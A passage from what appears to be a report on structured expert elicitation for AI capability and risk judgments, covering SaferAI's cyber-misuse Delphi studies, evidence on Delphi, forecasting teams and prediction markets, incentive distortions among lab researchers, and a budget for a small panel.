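| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
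| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

The mean rose from 44% to 48%. Answers within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. Group A thought a model able to solve such a hard problem would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought real malware development was much messier than an isolated challenge.

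Either group alone would have looked like a consensus. The two cannot both be close to the truth, so agreement within a group is weak evidence of accuracy. The disagreement was still useful because it showed what to measure next. A trial of people doing realistic work could settle whether success at hacking challenges carries over to real operations, while adding more challenges would not.

On the easiest task, one expert went from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The other six had started between 25% and 35%. It is unclear from the numbers alone whether that expert had corrected a misunderstanding or given in to the majority. Organisers can find out by asking people to write down why they changed their answers.

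The workshop was small and rushed. Two of its nine participants left after the first hour, and the organisers excluded two others who had misread the question, which left only five people's answers for the later tasks. Some participants also felt inclined to give higher answers because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### The full-scale version

SaferAI's second study (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*) was much more demanding. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The risk model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into the network, with five levels of AI ability for each, so each expert gave up to 50 estimates per round.

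For each estimate, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which this format produced less overconfidence than asking for fixed quantiles.

Experts' ranges need converting to a common confidence level before anyone can compare them. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 40% and a range of 30% to 60%, and is 60% confident in that range. A simple conversion to a 90% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 25% to 70%. Cooke's classical model scores fixed quantiles, so a company that wants performance weights should either ask experts for those quantiles directly or choose its conversion in advance.

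After the first round, superforecasters led an online discussion and questioned the experts about their reasons. The experts then gave their second estimates privately. To combine these estimates, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew the values for every factor from that expert's answers. This gave the experts equal weight and kept together answers that came from the same view of the attack.

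The process also exposed odd answers. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. A facilitator who sees such answers before the discussion can ask about them, as long as the same checks apply to high and low answers. Anthropic's follow-ups on Opus 4.6 did not apply the same checks to both.

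One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The team therefore also simulated experts by giving a language model several professional profiles. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites another study in which simulated ratings were biased upward, so a company cannot assume that the error always goes in one direction.

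### Does structure make groups more accurate?

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two. It did better than averaging people's separate answers in 12 studies, did worse in two, and tied in two.

Delphi beat a meeting in five of six untied comparisons and a plain average in 12 of 14. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would do at least this well about 11% of the time against a meeting and less than 1% of the time against a plain average. The evidence that Delphi improves on a plain average is therefore stronger, mainly because there were more studies. These counts also don't measure how large the improvements were.

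Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. They also warned that the versions tested in laboratories differed from what Delphi's inventors intended, for example in how much the panellists knew and what feedback they received. *BARD* (2020) adds that nobody had tested Delphi on complex reasoning problems. Judging whether a model can do a researcher's job is more like those problems than like the short forecasts and factual estimates in most experiments.

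Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods directly. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and asked each group ten factual questions with percentage answers, such as what share of the US population was 65 or older in 2000. The average errors were:

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
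| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

Delphi had 22% less error than meetings, but the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant overall. Delphi was clearly better than meetings on two questions and never clearly worse. Of the three structured methods, only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the average of the members' first estimates. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking people separately and averaging their answers, which takes very little time.

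The experiment's conditions favoured meetings because the students had no bosses present and mostly drew on the same general knowledge. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to help more when there is a hierarchy or when group members know different things, but they did not test this.

The students liked talking in person and rated nominal groups best on most measures. Those in ordinary meetings also rated the process well but had the least confidence in their group's answers. Delphi participants had the most confidence, although they also reported the most disagreement. A manager who judges a meeting by how well people got on could easily choose a less accurate method.

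### Training, teams and tracking

The Good Judgment Project produced the largest body of evidence on group forecasting. It won a US intelligence community-sponsored tournament in forecasting world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) attribute the win to training, teams and tracking. Training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Teams let them share information and question each other's reasons. Tracking put the most accurate 2% of forecasters together in elite teams.

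Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each year of a four-year series. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. Few steps in this report take so little time, and a company could train its researchers once and benefit in every later survey.

Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. The underlying research, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), covered 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events.

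Unlike people in an ordinary meeting, members of these teams recorded individual probabilities, received scores and could update their forecasts for months. A later analysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, disputes the 2014 findings about teams and training, arguing that uncontrolled differences in method affected the statistical conclusions. Because of the separate four-year study, the case for training is somewhat stronger than the case for teams.

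Tracking is harder for a single company to copy, because the top 2% of a 50-person team is one person. The tournament could pick its top 2% from a large pool of people who had answered many questions.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on what happens. If a contract pays $1 when a model passes a test and its price is 30 cents, the market's estimate is roughly 30%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. People with strong evidence therefore have a reason to act on it, even if they would keep quiet in a meeting.

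In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 world events by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the polls. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, and corrected the averages for past errors. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

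Companies have also run internal markets. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied those at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than that of the companies' expert forecasts, which means the typical error was up to about 13% lower.

Prices in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. An earlier paper by Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that newly hired employees tended to bet on optimistic outcomes, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike. The optimism generally shrank over time, partly because more experienced traders bet against it.

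At an AI company, optimism could push estimates either way. An enthusiastic employee might overestimate what a model can do, or underestimate the chance that it needs safeguards that would delay its release.

In *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, Chen, Fine and Huberman warn that low trading volume, manipulation and failures to pass on information get worse in prediction markets when traders are few and inexperienced. Graefe and Armstrong's students found markets the hardest method to use. In *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, Graefe reports a field experiment in which markets were as accurate as Delphi on long-term questions, so the extra difficulty brought no clear gain.

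A prediction market needs questions whose outcomes can settle the bets. "Will the next checkpoint score above 60% on this test?" works, but "Can the model replace a junior researcher?" may never get an agreed answer. A company with 16 researchers will usually do better with a poll, and can save markets for measurable questions that hundreds of employees can trade on.

### When discussion does not settle the matter

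Even long and well-organised discussion can leave people far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters debated in teams over several months, but their views barely converged. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

This does not prove the discussion failed. If the evidence supports several views, honest people may still disagree after hearing all of it, and forcing them to agree would hide how uncertain the answer is. But another month of debate would probably have changed little. A company whose researchers are still far apart after one good discussion should report the split and look for a test that would narrow it.

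### Incentives inside a laboratory

The experiments mostly involved people with nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Researchers at an AI company who own shares, hope for promotion or have spent a year on the model may not want to delay its release. Other employees may want a delay because they think the company is moving too fast, or may exaggerate the model's ability because they are proud of it. Because these motives can bias answers in different directions, adding a fixed amount to every answer can't correct for them.

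The Brier score makes honesty the best policy only if nothing else depends on the answer. Suppose a company pays each researcher $1,000 minus $1,000 times their Brier score. One researcher's shares would lose $20,000 in value if the release were delayed, and moving her answer from 0% to 100% would raise the chance of a delay by one percentage point. That move would therefore cost her $200 in expected share value. If she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the part of her expected loss that depends on her answer is

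1,000(*p* − *q*)² + 200*p*.

This is smallest at *p* = *q* − 200/2,000, or *q* − 0.10. If she believes the probability is 20%, she does best by reporting 10%. A prize ten times larger would reduce the distortion to one percentage point, but no prize works if the question never gets a clear answer.

Performance weights can make the problem worse by giving one person more influence. If the same change in her answer raised the chance of a delay by ten points, it would cost her $2,000. With the original prize, her best answer would then be 0% whatever she believed, and the distortion would not show up in her seed scores.

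A company can reduce this risk by publishing the weighting rule in advance but keeping individual weights secret until everyone has answered. It can cap any one person's weight and compare shareholders' answers with everyone else's. It can also ask about something measurable, such as how many of ten projects the model will finish, and leave the release decision to a separate group. A researcher can still guess which answer is convenient, but will have less control over the outcome and be more likely to be visibly wrong.

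### Anonymity, facilitators and written dissent

Anonymity protects a junior researcher who disagrees with a manager, but it makes it harder to ask the person who saw a failure for details. In a team of 16, colleagues may also recognise each other's arguments or writing. Complete anonymity would prevent the company from recording each person's accuracy, but the facilitator can solve this by giving everyone a permanent code and keeping the list matching codes to names away from managers.

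A good facilitator draws out quiet members and makes sure that everyone sees the important evidence. OTexts' *The Delphi method* says that an effective facilitator can dramatically improve a Delphi panel's chance of success. An outside facilitator has less reason to favour an answer that suits the company, but needs access to confidential results and enough technical knowledge to notice a weak argument. The company still has some influence if it chooses and pays the facilitator.

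Outsiders can also check whether reviewers are paying attention. SaferAI's team secretly changed three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons behind those three, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer is too few to prove much, but a company could run the same test on its own reviewers in an afternoon.

Written dissent keeps a minority view from disappearing into an average. If 14 of 16 researchers give estimates near 2% and two give 60%, the report to the decision-maker should include the two dissenters' reasons and what evidence would change their minds. Writing this down takes perhaps an hour per dissenter, and it may make people cautious because lawyers or journalists could later read it. To help with this, the company should limit who sees the names without restricting who can read the arguments.

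### When structure is worth the time

If a test would settle the question in a day or two, the company should briefly discuss what counts as success and then just run the test.

Informal talk is enough when a decision is easy to reverse, everyone has seen the same evidence, or the question is still too vague to answer. One engineer who knows why a test failed can settle some disagreements in five minutes. Asking 16 people to estimate the cause would be slower and probably less accurate.

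Structured elicitation is most useful when no quick test exists, a mistake would have serious consequences, people hold different evidence, and some have power over others. Judging whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold often meets all of these conditions. Structured elicitation also leaves a record that helps outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is. Even without that consensus, a regulator can check whether a company followed a procedure it wrote down beforehand.

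Here is a rough budget for a panel of 12 over ten working days. The estimated hours cover a few target questions and about ten seed questions, much less than SaferAI's full study required.

| Working day | Step | Hours per respondent | Organisers' total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Write and test the questions, and fix the combination rule | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | Train respondents and explain the questions | 1 | 2 |
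| 5–6 | Try the model on set tasks and read key transcripts | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Give private first answers, with reasons | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Discuss in two groups of six, then exchange notes | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | Give private second answers and explain any change | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | Combine the answers and write up dissent | 0 | 8 |

The panel takes 108 hours in total, 66 for the respondents and 42 for the organisers. At $200 an hour, that costs about $22,000. If a wrong decision would cost $1 million, the panel is worth running if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than about two percentage points. Later panels should take less time because the company can reuse the training and many of the questions.

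Participants also tend to drop out of panels with several rounds, as *Forecasting* (2020) points out, so the organisers should book everyone's time before the first round. A "real-time" Delphi, in which people can see new comments and revise their answers at any time, can shorten the middle of the schedule.

If the organisers have only one day, they should keep the private first answers and drop the second round. Twelve people can each spend 15 minutes answering a clearly worded question with a range and a reason, for a total of three hours of staff time. The organisers can then average the answers and use any remaining time to question the people who gave the highest and lowest ones.
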